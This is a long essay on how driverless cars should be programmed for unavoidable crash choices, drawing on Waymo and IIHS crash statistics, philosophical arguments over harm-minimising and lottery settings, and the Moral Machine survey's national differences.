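A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), compared 56.7 million of Waymo's driverless miles with human driving. Of eleven types of crash, collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most.

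The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, then published an independent comparison in July 2026, covering San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, and the comparison used 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years (Carrier Management, 2026). That is 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

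Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers'.

The largest data set is Waymo's own, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

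Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a government estimate, go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The age of the cars doesn't explain the reduction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

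Other limits are harder to remove. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a sober and attentive driver would be a tougher comparison. Quartz (2026) also points out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

None of these studies tests an ethics setting, because they compare robotaxis with human drivers, not with other robotaxis. They also don't separate crashes where the car could have hit someone else from those where it had no alternative. A fleet with an excellent rule for choosing between possible crashes and a fleet with no such rule could produce nearly the same figures.

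In Waymo's data, crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93% and those that injured cyclists by 86%, compared with 82% for injury crashes overall. This suggests that pedestrians have not missed out on the safety gains, as they did with the nine-to-one company in Bonnefon's example.

People in other vehicles have gained less. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo fell by about 95%. Subtracting these from all airbag crashes shows that crashes in which only another vehicle's airbag went off fell by a little over half, from roughly 0.55 to 0.24 per million miles. This probably has more to do with other drivers than with any priority in the software. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, and a robotaxi can do little about a driver who isn't watching the car in front.

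### How often a crash choice comes up

No company or regulator appears to publish a count of crash choices, and some critics of the debate think such choices will hardly ever happen. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, calls this the "Not Going to Happen Argument" and rejects it as a reason to ignore trolley cases. But how often these choices happen still affects how much good an ethics setting would do.

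Waymo's figures imply about 180 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, so crash choices that injured someone arose at most about once every 1.5 million miles. The true rate is surely much lower, since 88 of those crashes were front-to-rear, and a car hit from behind often has nowhere to go. Only about three of the 180 caused a serious injury or a death.

This limit leaves out crash choices in which nobody was hurt. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because the company excludes those to match police records. The figures would therefore omit Lin's example of the car that moves aside and lets a truck through to the children, although an ethics setting should cover that kind of case.

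Suppose, generously, that one in ten of the 180 crashes involved a choice and that a better rule would have prevented injury in half of those. The rule would have prevented about nine injury crashes, compared with the 841 that Waymo's cars avoided by driving better than people. At the same rate, it would prevent more than 7,000 over the 222 billion miles that human drivers covered in the IIHS study. Better rules would therefore prevent far fewer injuries than better driving, but they could still protect a large number of people if driverless cars became common.

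Keeping safer cars off the road until everyone agreed on the perfect ethics setting would do more harm than good. This is a reason to accept an imperfect setting, or to start with none and add one later.

### From "some ethics" to "any ethics"

The view that almost any considered rule is better than none goes beyond what the four premises support. A program that spares men before women, or the rich before the poor, is a programmed morality, but it would not be progress.

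The sexist program would be unfair even if it caused no extra deaths. Suppose cars face 1,000 choices between hitting one man and hitting one woman, and whoever is hit always dies. If men and women are equally likely to be standing in the lane, cars that simply brake will kill about 500 of each. Cars that favour men will kill 1,000 women. The total is the same, so the program passes the harm test, but its programmers could not give a reason for it that the women ought to accept.

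A program that favours the rich could fail the harm test too, if it steered a car into three poor pedestrians to spare one wealthy one. An engineer is unlikely to write that rule openly, but the software in Goodall's example comes close to it by accident, because it minimises repair costs and so steers towards the cheaper of two vehicles.

Consistency makes a prejudiced program worse. A prejudiced driver may never face a choice in a crash, and one who does has only two seconds to act on the prejudice, but a fleet running a prejudiced program applies the same prejudice whenever such a choice arises. The fourth premise therefore supports a rule only if the rule is good, and publishing a bad rule helps only if someone then has the power to change it.

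Even a well-meant rule can sort people by personal features. Nyholm and Smids mention that software might use facial recognition to estimate a pedestrian's age. An old person is more likely than a young one to die from the same impact, so a car that used this information to minimise deaths would tend to steer towards the young. Leaving age out makes the estimates of harm less accurate, so some preventable deaths will happen. Nyholm and Smids take no side on whether the car should take older people's frailty into account.

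### A setting that is good enough

If some programs make things worse, the argument needs a minimum standard. Jenkins (2016) offers a starting point in *The “good enough” ethical setting for self-driving cars*. He doubts that anyone will find a rule everybody accepts, because every proposal leads to some result that seems wrong.

Minimising harm, for instance, could mean hurting as few people as possible or avoiding the worst injuries. These goals conflict when a car can either hit one person head-on or leave the road and slightly injure several. Minimising harm could also reward recklessness. Jenkins imagines a driver who plays chicken with a driverless car by speeding towards it on the wrong side of the road. A car programmed only to minimise total harm might endanger its own passengers to save him. Jenkins considers giving less weight to harm that falls on lawbreakers, but then someone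 has to decide how much less for each offence, since driving slightly over the speed limit is not as serious as playing chicken.

Jenkins therefore proposes looking for an overlapping consensus, a set of rules that people with different moral views can all accept, perhaps for different reasons. The candidates are algorithms that are technically feasible, morally justified and legally defensible. In 2016 he thought engineers could not yet predict the severity of a crash reliably enough. The planner later developed by Geisslinger and colleagues has at least narrowed that gap.

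To serve as a legal minimum, Jenkins's conditions would need more detail. A regulator could require the maker to show that the setting causes no more total expected harm than the default manoeuvre across a wide range of simulated crash choices. The setting should ignore sex, wealth and similar personal features. The maker should publish the rule with its reasons and keep records that let outsiders check what the cars do.

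The self-protective setting would probably fail the first requirement. If the wall is straight ahead and the pedestrians are to one side, the car would swerve towards the pedestrians, raising expected deaths from the default's 0.44 to 0.61. The sexist program would fail the second requirement. The harm-minimising setting would pass both if its estimates were good enough.

A further requirement, that no group should be worse off than with the default, is probably too strict. In the original version of the crash, the harm-minimising setting raises the passenger's risk from 0.01 to 0.40. If such crashes were common enough, passengers as a group would be worse off, and the regulator would have to reject a rule that saved lives overall. A weaker version would require only that no group be worse off than with human drivers. Since driverless cars crash so much less, their passengers could take on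 some extra risk in a crash and still be safer than before. But the weaker version would also allow the nine-to-one company wherever many pedestrians had been dying, so it cannot be the only protection for fairness.

### Whether a planned death is worse than an accident

Some people think it is wrong to program a car to hit anyone, even if fewer people die as a result. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) reports that the philosopher John Harris objects to the idea that cars should "target" some people instead of others. Harris thinks this would let machines judge who lives and condemn the rest to death.

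An example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, which Nyholm also describes, shows why the objection is hard to dismiss. In 1996 Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance whose makers must program it either always to get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if it hits pedestrians on the way, or never to do so. Many people would surely reject the first program even if it saved more people than it killed.

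The ambulance, though, could slow down and hurt none of the pedestrians, whereas in a crash choice somebody is in danger whatever the car does. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* notes, much as Tidman did, that leaving the car's response unprogrammed would not remove that danger. A death that was foreseen would still not be an accident just because the car had no rule for it.

This reply works well when everyone involved is already in danger, but less well for the cyclist on the verge, who was safe until the car turned. Jenkins notes that the law tends to share this intuition. A judge might condemn a car that steered away from five people and into one, because it did harm, but excuse a car that carried on into the five. Jenkins points out that a doctor can also kill a patient by withholding treatment, so the distinction between doing harm and allowing it may not justify the extra deaths,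 and perhaps the law should change.

A minimum standard could partly answer the objection by letting a car endanger someone who would otherwise be safe only if this greatly reduces total risk. Driving onto the verge would then be hard to defend, since it puts a 0.25 risk on the cyclist and lowers expected deaths only from 0.61 to 0.55.

Public reactions to such deaths may depend partly on whether a human or a machine was driving. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023) asked people to judge crashes that had already happened. In the first of two online experiments, 187 participants read about a human driver and 173 read about a driverless car in otherwise identical scenarios. The driver or the driverless car sacrificed either the person inside the vehicle or the pedestrians, who numbered one, two or five.

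Participants judged an action more favourably the more lives it spared, whether a human or the car was driving. But they always found the action more justifiable when the human driver took it than when the car did. The second experiment added a driverless car called Alina, described as if it had a mind, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the first experiment, the gap also seemed to depend on how many lives the action saved and on whether the driver sacrificed himself, but those effects were small and the second experiment did not confirm them.

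These results give little support to the view that planned deaths are worse. Participants judged the car more harshly whichever action it took, so their judgements don't favour one kind of program over another. Calling a car Alina doesn't change how carefully its designers planned the crash, so at least part of the gap must come from something other than planning. The first sample was mostly women, with an average age of 27, and other groups might react differently.

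Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Expecting more of designers than of drivers is reasonable, but if judging driverless cars more harshly kept people in human-driven ones, more of them would be hurt.

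### Whether programmed morality would freeze present values

Programmed ethics might also hinder later moral progress, even if it is an improvement now. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that machines that make moral decisions could entrench today's values. They define a moral machine as one that works with representations of moral values, which includes a driverless car that decides whether to hit three adults or two children but not a fire alarm.

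They argue that the market will lead companies to build in the values most people already hold, because people trust machines more when the machines' judgements match their own. Users will then get used to leaving moral decisions to machines, much as pilots come to rely too heavily on an autopilot, and will question those decisions less. But moral progress has mostly come from minorities who persuaded, set an example or made sacrifices until the majority changed its mind. The more decisions people hand over to machines, the fewer such minorities can influence.

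Kenward and Sinclair compare this to English employment law, where rules that lawyers once thought suitable for masters and servants survived into an age of employers and employees, partly because later law had built on them.

Kenward and Sinclair argue that programming better values than the majority's would not solve the problem. Engineers have no democratic authority to decide which values are better. People also tend to resent those who seem to claim the moral high ground, and they may resent a machine even more. Kenward and Sinclair's main concern is the environment, where they think present values are dangerously inadequate. They assume only that a change in values counts as progress if it makes people behave in ways that substantially reduce the risk of catastrophic suffering without increasing violations of human rights.

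They concede that the size of the risk is hard to judge because few machines yet make moral decisions, and that machines with progressive values might sometimes help. The risk seems smaller for crash choices than for machines that give moral advice. Hardly anyone asks a car what is right, and the car replaces a driver's two-second reflex, which no social movement has done much to reform. A car that always brakes in its lane also fixes a priority. It would not be a moral machine by their definition, but the people in the lane would still bear the risk, and there would be no stated value to challenge.

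Being able to revise a rule achieves little unless somebody has to review it. Programmers can revise software, and Nyholm and Smids, drawing on Gogoll and Müller, count this among the differences between a car and a trolley case. But Parliament could revise employment law too, and old rules survived anyway. A minimum standard could require review by giving each ethics setting an expiry date, after which the maker would have to justify it again to a regulator, using the crash records and hearing from the pedestrians and cyclists who had lived with it.

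## The case for no ethics settings, or for a lottery

A legal minimum standard is useful only if some ethics setting could meet it. Bracanović thinks none could, because any rule that lets a car choose one life over another does serious moral damage, whoever writes it. He prefers cars without ethics settings, even though he accepts that more people would die.

Bracanović uses "moral damage" to mean breaking principles that are central to the two main traditions in ethics. Deontologists hold that people have rights and duties that good results cannot override. Utilitarians judge actions by their effect on everyone's wellbeing, counting each person equally. He argues that personal and mandatory settings fail by the standards of both, so readers can reach his conclusion from either tradition.

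### Why he rejects personal and mandatory settings

Bracanović expects owners to choose selfish settings, and cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves. For a deontologist, acting from selfish motives is the opposite of acting morally. A selfish setting also breaks Kant's rule against using people merely as means. Someone who orders a pizza uses the delivery driver as a means, but the driver has agreed to this and is paid, whereas pedestrians have not agreed to die to save a passenger. A utilitarian would object that the setting puts the owner's interests above other people's, and that more people would die if most cars had it. Gogoll and Müller add that even generous owners would eventually switch to selfish settings.

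A mandatory setting avoids selfishness, but Bracanović thinks it takes moral decisions away from individuals when those decisions matter most. He draws on a 2017 report by a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving, which warned that it would be paternalistic for the state to prescribe the correct choice between lives. Kant's rule also applies to the state. He imagines a committee that can freeze time during a crash and deliberate as long as it likes about whom the car should hit. If the committee didn't consult the people in danger, it would still be using them merely as means. He doesn't think a referendum would help either, because a majority can be wrong.

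He concedes that a mandatory setting would save the most lives. Cars with no ethics settings would come second and cars with personal settings last. He prefers cars with no settings because they offer the best ratio of lives saved to moral damage done.

He would leave ethics settings out even if cars without them eliminated 80% of road deaths and adding them would eliminate the rest, because he thinks how people save lives matters as well as how many they save. He points out that torturing kidnappers might save lives too, but most people still reject it.

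The actual loss of safety is probably much smaller. Going by rough figures from Waymo's record, better rules for crash choices would prevent about nine injury crashes over a distance in which better driving prevented 841. If the policy gives up only about 1% of the safety gain, Bracanović needs to show much less moral damage to justify it. But he still has to show that the settings do this damage and that cars without them don't.

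The objection about autonomy seems to fail here, because a ban on ethics settings, like a mandatory setting, is a single policy that the state imposes on everyone. Under a ban, every car would presumably brake in its lane, and passengers would have no more say than under a mandatory setting. A passenger willing to hit a wall to spare three children could not set the car to do so.

The objection about using people as means depends on what counts as using someone. In the Bridge version of the trolley problem, the large man's body stops the trolley, so the plan works only if he is there. A car that steers onto a verge gets no benefit from hitting a cyclist there, and the manoeuvre would work better if the verge were empty, so in this narrow sense the car doesn't use the cyclist. Bracanović has a broader sense in mind, which depends on whether the victim would have consented. But the pedestrians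 in the lane haven't consented to the default manoeuvre either.

The German commission was also less strict than Bracanović's quotations suggest. He cites its view that sacrificing one person to save several is impermissible. But in TUM's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a member said the commission had debated the point at length and concluded that reducing the number of casualties could be justified. The interviewer asked how this fitted with the German constitutional court's ruling that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane, even one heading for a much larger number of people. The member replied that the people on the plane are identifiable, whereas a general program reduces casualties without anyone knowing beforehand who the victims will be.

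### The transplant case and the survival lottery

Bracanović argues that even utilitarians shouldn't welcome a mandatory setting that minimises harm, and he borrows a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman to show why. Five hospital patients are dying, and each needs a different organ. A healthy man with the right tissue type is in the hospital for routine tests. Killing him and distributing his organs would save all five.

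Most utilitarians reject this, even though one death is better than five. If hospitals did this, people would be afraid to go to them, and more might die in the long run. Doctors would also misjudge when a killing was for the best.

Letting a computer choose the victim would not remove the fear. In 1975 John Harris, the philosopher who objects to cars that "target" people, described a survival lottery in which everyone receives a number. Whenever transplants could save two or more dying patients and no organs are available, a computer draws the number of a suitable donor, and doctors kill that person. Harris noted that the terror and distress would remain even though the doctors no longer make the choice.

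Bracanović thinks a mandatory setting would cause similar distress. The man in room 306 dies because he chose that hospital on that day, and a pedestrian sacrificed by a harm-minimising car dies because she crossed a street when other people there happened to outnumber her. Bracanović considers the car more frightening, because a donor who matches five patients is a freak coincidence, while almost everyone uses the roads every day. It would be worse still if the software considered people's health, jobs or criminal records and officials couldn't explain its decisions.

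### Does the comparison hold?

The usual reply is that a harm-minimising setting lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in a crash, so even self-interested people would have reason to choose it. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* examines this argument.

Bracanović anticipates this reply. He says that killing healthy donors could also improve everyone's chances of survival, and people would still find it unacceptable. He is right that lowering people's risk in advance isn't enough to justify a practice, since that would also justify the survival lottery.

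The transplant case also differs from a crash because the man in room 306 is in no danger until a doctor decides to kill him, and if the doctors leave him alone, disease kills the five. In a crash, the car itself will hit somebody. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen argues that minimising harm is plausible when every option infringes equally strong rights. A driver who has to hit either one innocent person or three should steer towards the one. The doctors, however, can leave the man alone, which infringes nobody's rights. The comparison is therefore weak when the car already threatens everyone involved, though it has some force for a bystander whom the car would otherwise miss.

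The argument about fear depends on facts that Bracanović doesn't supply. He says his aim is conceptual, and that he isn't trying to settle how a mandatory setting would affect people's state of mind. But a utilitarian who rejects a life-saving policy because it might cause fear needs some idea of how much fear it would cause.

There are reasons to expect less anxiety than in the hospital. Pedestrians already know that a car might kill them, and the setting would make that less likely overall. Crashes that involve a choice are also rare, even if almost everyone uses the roads. If one in ten of Waymo's injury crashes involved a choice, which is a generous assumption, there was one such crash for every 15 million miles. Someone who rode 10,000 miles a year would be in one about every 1,500 years. But Bracanović notes that people don't always fear things in proportion to the odds, so some might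 still be anxious.

His point about luck also applies to his own proposal. A woman who dies because a car braked in its lane would have lived if she had crossed another street. Bad luck put her in the car's path, just as it puts someone else in the smaller group. If such luck makes a mandatory setting frightening, it should make the default manoeuvre frightening too.

### Does braking treat people as equals?

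Treating everyone alike can mean more than one thing, as Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) show in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. A choice is impartial if certain facts, such as the victims' age or sex, have no influence on it. Someone might defend the default of braking in the lane because it is impartial in this sense. But it doesn't give people an equal chance of survival, since the person in the lane bears nearly all the risk.

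Impartiality also rules out only some reasons for choosing, so the software needs a further rule to determine what the car does. Staying on course, choosing at random, alternating between victims and always swerving left are all impartial, but they kill different people.

The default probably wouldn't give people equal chances over a lifetime, because some people are in a car's path more often than others. Road workers spend whole shifts there. People who walk slowly take longer to cross, and people in neighbourhoods without crossings have to step into traffic. A rule that always endangers whoever is in the lane would put these groups at a stable disadvantage, even if its author had never thought about them. Under the fairness test, this is structural discrimination, although the size of the effect is unknown.

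Even so, members of the public seem to find the default acceptable. Paulo and his co-authors asked 102 people how to program a car with faulty brakes that would kill one of two people. The pairs were a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Participants could save either person or pick an impartial rule, which differed between versions. They picked the impartial rule 76% of the time when it was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random and 61% when it was to alternate.

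Participants' support for impartiality depended on who the potential victims were. They chose it in 90% of the answers about a man and a woman, 74% of those about a doctor and a homeless person, and 41% of those about a child and an elderly person. So most people would want a car to ignore sex, but many would want it to save the child over the elderly person.

The sample was small, and nobody had to choose directly between staying on course and a random draw. Every option also killed one person, so we can't tell from the answers whether people would accept staying on course if it killed more people than swerving. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a car is about to hit a mother and her child and can save either one by swerving. Staying on course is impartial but kills both.

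### The argument for a lottery

A lottery is an ethics setting, because someone programs how the car distributes risk. It would therefore be odd to defend a lottery as a version of Bracanović's policy. But a lottery could answer one complaint against his default, that people in the lane have no chance of being spared.

Suppose two people have equally strong claims to safety and the car can spare only one. If it always spares the person at the roadside, the other person's claim counts for nothing. A coin toss gives each a 50% chance of being spared, and neither can complain that the software ranked them lower. The odds also don't depend on where people work or how a city builds its streets.

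Software would be better than people at running a lottery. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, note that people struggle to make random choices in their heads and sometimes cheat when they toss a coin in private. A program can make the draw instantly, and outsiders can check its code to see that the odds were fair.

Lin objects that a random choice ignores reasons there may be for preferring one outcome. In one of Kauppinen's examples, three drunken students race each other home and jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath, where a man called Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to endanger Sven, even to save three people, because the students created the danger by being reckless. A coin toss would give Sven a 50% chance of being hit, even though he did nothing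 to create the danger.

The objection is weaker when the software can't detect the reasons a lottery would ignore. Kauppinen himself thinks people are better than AI systems at judging quickly who is responsible for a dangerous situation. If a car's sensors detect only two human shapes, the software may have no reason to favor either person. The case for a lottery is therefore strongest when the options look about equally bad and the software has almost no information about the people involved.

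Davnall's point about tyres still applies to a lottery, so a car on its own that swerves because of a draw may hit someone at a higher speed than if it had braked. The draw should also leave out any option that is worse for somebody and better for nobody, so in the case of the mother and child, the car should draw between the two swerves and never stay on course.

### Weighted lotteries

The software can usually count people, even if it knows little else about them. If a car must kill either one person or five, tossing a coin kills three people on average, while always sparing the larger group kills one. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that numbers alone give no reason to save the larger group, and was prepared to toss a coin. Most people will think that equal chances don't justify an average of two extra deaths.

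A weighted lottery is a compromise, in which a larger group has a better chance of being spared but not a guarantee. One way to set the odds is to draw one person at random from everyone in danger and spare that person's whole group. With groups of size a and b, the expected number of deaths is

D = 2ab / (a + b)

When a car must hit either one person or five, a lottery weighted by group size results in about 1.67 deaths on average. The single person has a one-in-six chance of survival, compared with none if the car always spares the larger group.

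Scharding (2020) argues in *Recognize Everyone’s Interests* that killing a smaller group because of numbers alone disrespects the humanity of the people in it, and defends an algorithm that would probably kill fewer people without relying on numbers alone. Someone might want a compromise like a weighted lottery because it has both of these features. The larger group usually survives, but only because each of its members had the same chance of being drawn as the person on the other side.

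Crashes in which everyone faces a different risk are harder. In the invented crash with the wall and the verge, an equal draw gives each manoeuvre a one-third chance but leaves the passenger with twice the cyclist's risk. The software could instead draw one of the four people at random and pick the manoeuvre safest for that person, breaking ties in favour of fewer expected deaths. It would then brake if it drew the passenger and hit the wall if it drew anyone else. Or it could set the odds of each manoeuvre so that everyone faces the same risk.

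| Rule | Odds of braking / wall / verge | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Cyclist | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always brake | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Always hit the wall | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Equal draw between manoeuvres | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Draw one person | 25 / 75 / 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Equal risk for everyone | 26 / 20 / 54 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

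All three lotteries cause fewer expected deaths than braking and more than hitting the wall. The equal-risk lottery keeps the highest risk to any one person as low as possible, but partly by endangering the cyclist, whom braking would not endanger. Drawing one person protects the cyclist completely and causes only 0.04 more expected deaths than hitting the wall, though the passenger still bears most of the danger.

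Anyone who wants a fair lottery has to decide what should get equal odds. Giving each manoeuvre equal odds may be the least defensible choice, since the result depends on how many manoeuvres the software happens to list. If it listed two slightly different ways of hitting the wall, the passenger's risk would rise for no good reason.

### What people choose when they can draw lots

Bodenschatz and colleagues ran three studies of whether people want machines to randomise, with 935 participants counted in the results.

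The first was a laboratory experiment with students in Germany. Participants earned an average of €8.70 by doing a tedious task. A decider then had to cancel the earnings of either one person or two others, or let the computer choose with equal odds. Of the 52 deciders who made a hypothetical choice, 56% cancelled one person's earnings and 35% let the computer choose. Of the 50 who decided over real money, 48% cancelled one person's earnings and 46% let the computer choose.

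The difference could easily be luck, since each condition had about 50 deciders, but it might mean that people are keener on a lottery when somebody will really suffer. The deciders can't have randomised to avoid finding out whom they had hurt, because they knew in advance that they would learn the result.

In the second study, another 72 students divided 100 points between three deciders according to how moral they thought each one's choice was. Half gave the most points to the decider who randomised, and 46% to the one who cancelled a single person's earnings. On average, the two received almost the same number of points. Bodenschatz and her co-authors conclude that moral considerations probably drove the choices in the first study. That is plausible, but these students were judging other people's decisions, and the original deciders may have had different motives.

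The researchers ran the third study, an online survey, in the United States because they regard its culture as more utilitarian than Germany's. In one scenario, an empty driverless car had to kill either one pedestrian or two others. Of 389 people, 68% wanted it to kill the one and 31% wanted it to choose at random. Another 372 people read about an algorithm that could send a specialist to only one of two Covid patients. One patient was 50 with a 75% chance of survival, and the other was 59 with an 85% chance. In this group, 51% preferred a random choice.

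People seem more willing to draw lots when it isn't clear which outcome is better. That fits Lin's objection quite well, since most participants in the car survey used the difference in numbers as a reason when there was one. The survey also counts against Bracanović's prediction that most people will never seriously want cars that choose between lives, because two thirds of the Americans wanted such a car even when a lottery was an option.

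The survey offered no option of staying on course, though, and the car was empty, so nobody had to imagine being its passenger. That probably matters a great deal, because *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* found that what people wanted the car to do depended strongly on whether they imagined themselves as passengers, pedestrians or observers.

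### A lottery as a compromise with passengers

Many people approve of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several others, but don't want to buy them. In *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, Bodenschatz (2025) suggests that randomising between sacrificing and protecting the passenger could help, because passengers would keep some chance of protection and society could still accept the car's program. Bodenschatz finds moral arguments for self-sacrifice, for self-preservation and for randomising between them, and thinks all three belong in the public debate.

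In the invented crash, the passenger's risk of death is 0.40 under a harm-minimising setting and 0.17 under an equal draw, but the draw adds 0.09 expected deaths. The draw could still be worth it if the lower risk persuaded people to use safer cars. On the rough figures of nine and 841 injury crashes, a harm-minimising setting would do more harm than good if it shifted just over 1% of travel back to human drivers.

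Participants in Krügel's German survey accepted tiny risks to themselves in everyday traffic for the benefit of others. A one-in-six chance of dying in a crash is much more frightening, and nobody seems to have tested whether buyers would accept it.

Unless the law banned the sale of self-protective cars, a lottery car would also have to compete with them. In the same crash, a self-protective car gives its passenger a risk of 0.01, so a buyer who rejected the harm-minimising car for selfish reasons would have the same reasons to reject the lottery car.

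## When makers and countries program different moralities

Cars with conflicting ethics settings could share the road even if no owner chose a setting. Suppose every carmaker adopts Geisslinger and colleagues' formula but picks its own weights. In the invented crash with the wall and the verge, a maker that gives equality 20% of the weight it gives average risk will build a car that hits the wall, while a maker that gives it 25% will build one that takes the verge. Both makers could defend their choice, and neither is trying to please selfish buyers.

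Software that learns from recorded driving can differ between companies even if no one programs the difference, because one company's drivers may leave cyclists more room than another's. Something similar could happen if makers used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to help with driving decisions. In 2025, bin Ahmad and Takemoto put crash dilemmas to 52 of these models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. The models varied in how closely their answers matched people's preferences, and the larger ones generally came closer.

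Governments can add to the differences. Germany's official guidelines forbid programming cars to distinguish between people by age, but a country where most people want to save children first might require it.

### What the Moral Machine found

The best-known evidence on national differences comes from the Moral Machine, the source of the brake-failure case. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 dilemmas in which the car would kill one of two groups, each with up to five characters, and users clicked on the outcome they preferred. Most dilemmas set young against old, men against women, fit against unfit, high status against low, people against pets, or more characters against fewer. The software also randomly varied who was in the car, whether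 saving a group meant swerving, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. In the brake-failure case, the three elderly pedestrians were crossing against the signal.

The researchers measured each preference as a difference in probability. The probability of surviving was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so users choosing between the two saved the young about three times in four. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the other figures. Only the preferences for people over pets (0.58) and for more lives over fewer (0.51) were stronger. The advantage was 0.35 for both law-abiding pedestrians and people of high status, and 0.16 for fit people. Users had weak preferences for women over men (0.12), pedestrians over passengers (0.10) and staying on course over swerving (0.06).

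Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and some countries with French influence. The preference for saving the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Users in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for saving women and fit people, and a weaker preference for saving people over pets.

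*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) takes scores for four countries from the project's website. A score of 0 marks the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 the strongest, so Japanese users may still have preferred to save more people even though Japan scored 0.00.

| Preference for saving | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
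| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| People of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The clusters differ mainly in how strongly they hold a preference, and these differences change what a car does only in some crashes. Suppose one country's cars are programmed to count a child as three elderly people and another's to count a child as one and a half. Both would save one child over one elderly person, and both would save four elderly people over one child. But if the choice were between one child and two elderly people, the first country's cars would save the child and the second's would save the elderly people.

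Some differences are hard to defend as local values. Users in countries with more economic inequality gave more priority to people of high status. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that weak egalitarian norms may explain both the inequality and the preference. Either way, a carmaker that copied this preference would build the inequality into its software.

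### Do the answers carry any authority?

John Harris thinks we can learn nothing from the Moral Machine about what cars should do. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019) he describes the project as an argument in four steps and says it fails at each one. In his account, researchers first find out what the public prefers, then use this to persuade owners and makers that the cars have the best solutions. They then treat public agreement as a moral licence, and finally conclude that cars may condemn people outside to save the people inside.

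In a recorded University of Oxford talk, *The moral status of so-called moral machines*, Harris more bluntly compares the survey to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people what shape they would prefer. He holds that a moral judgement has to weigh the considerations on each side and give reasons, whereas users of the website only had to click. Jurors at least hear evidence and argument before they decide.

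Harris thinks the law is a better guide to public morality than an online survey, because courts and legislatures have refined it over centuries. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing a cabin boy to eat him, and rejected their defence that the killing was necessary to save lives. Harris doubts that a survey will overturn the principle behind that ruling. In the brake-failure case, he thinks the car should obviously hit the barrier, since its passengers have airbags and crumple zones and the pedestrians have no such protection. He thinks a car should always risk itself and its occupants rather than choose between groups of bystanders.

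Harris is right that a popular preference isn't a justification, and a setting that rested only on the survey would fail the reasons test. But Awad and colleagues mostly claim less than he attributes to them. They write that public preferences shouldn't necessarily be the main basis for policy, but that policymakers should know about them because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant. Rahwan, one of the researchers, told Prospect that policymakers often have to protect basic rights even if the majority objects. Still, the researchers end the paper by hoping for machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences", so Harris's reading has some basis in the text.

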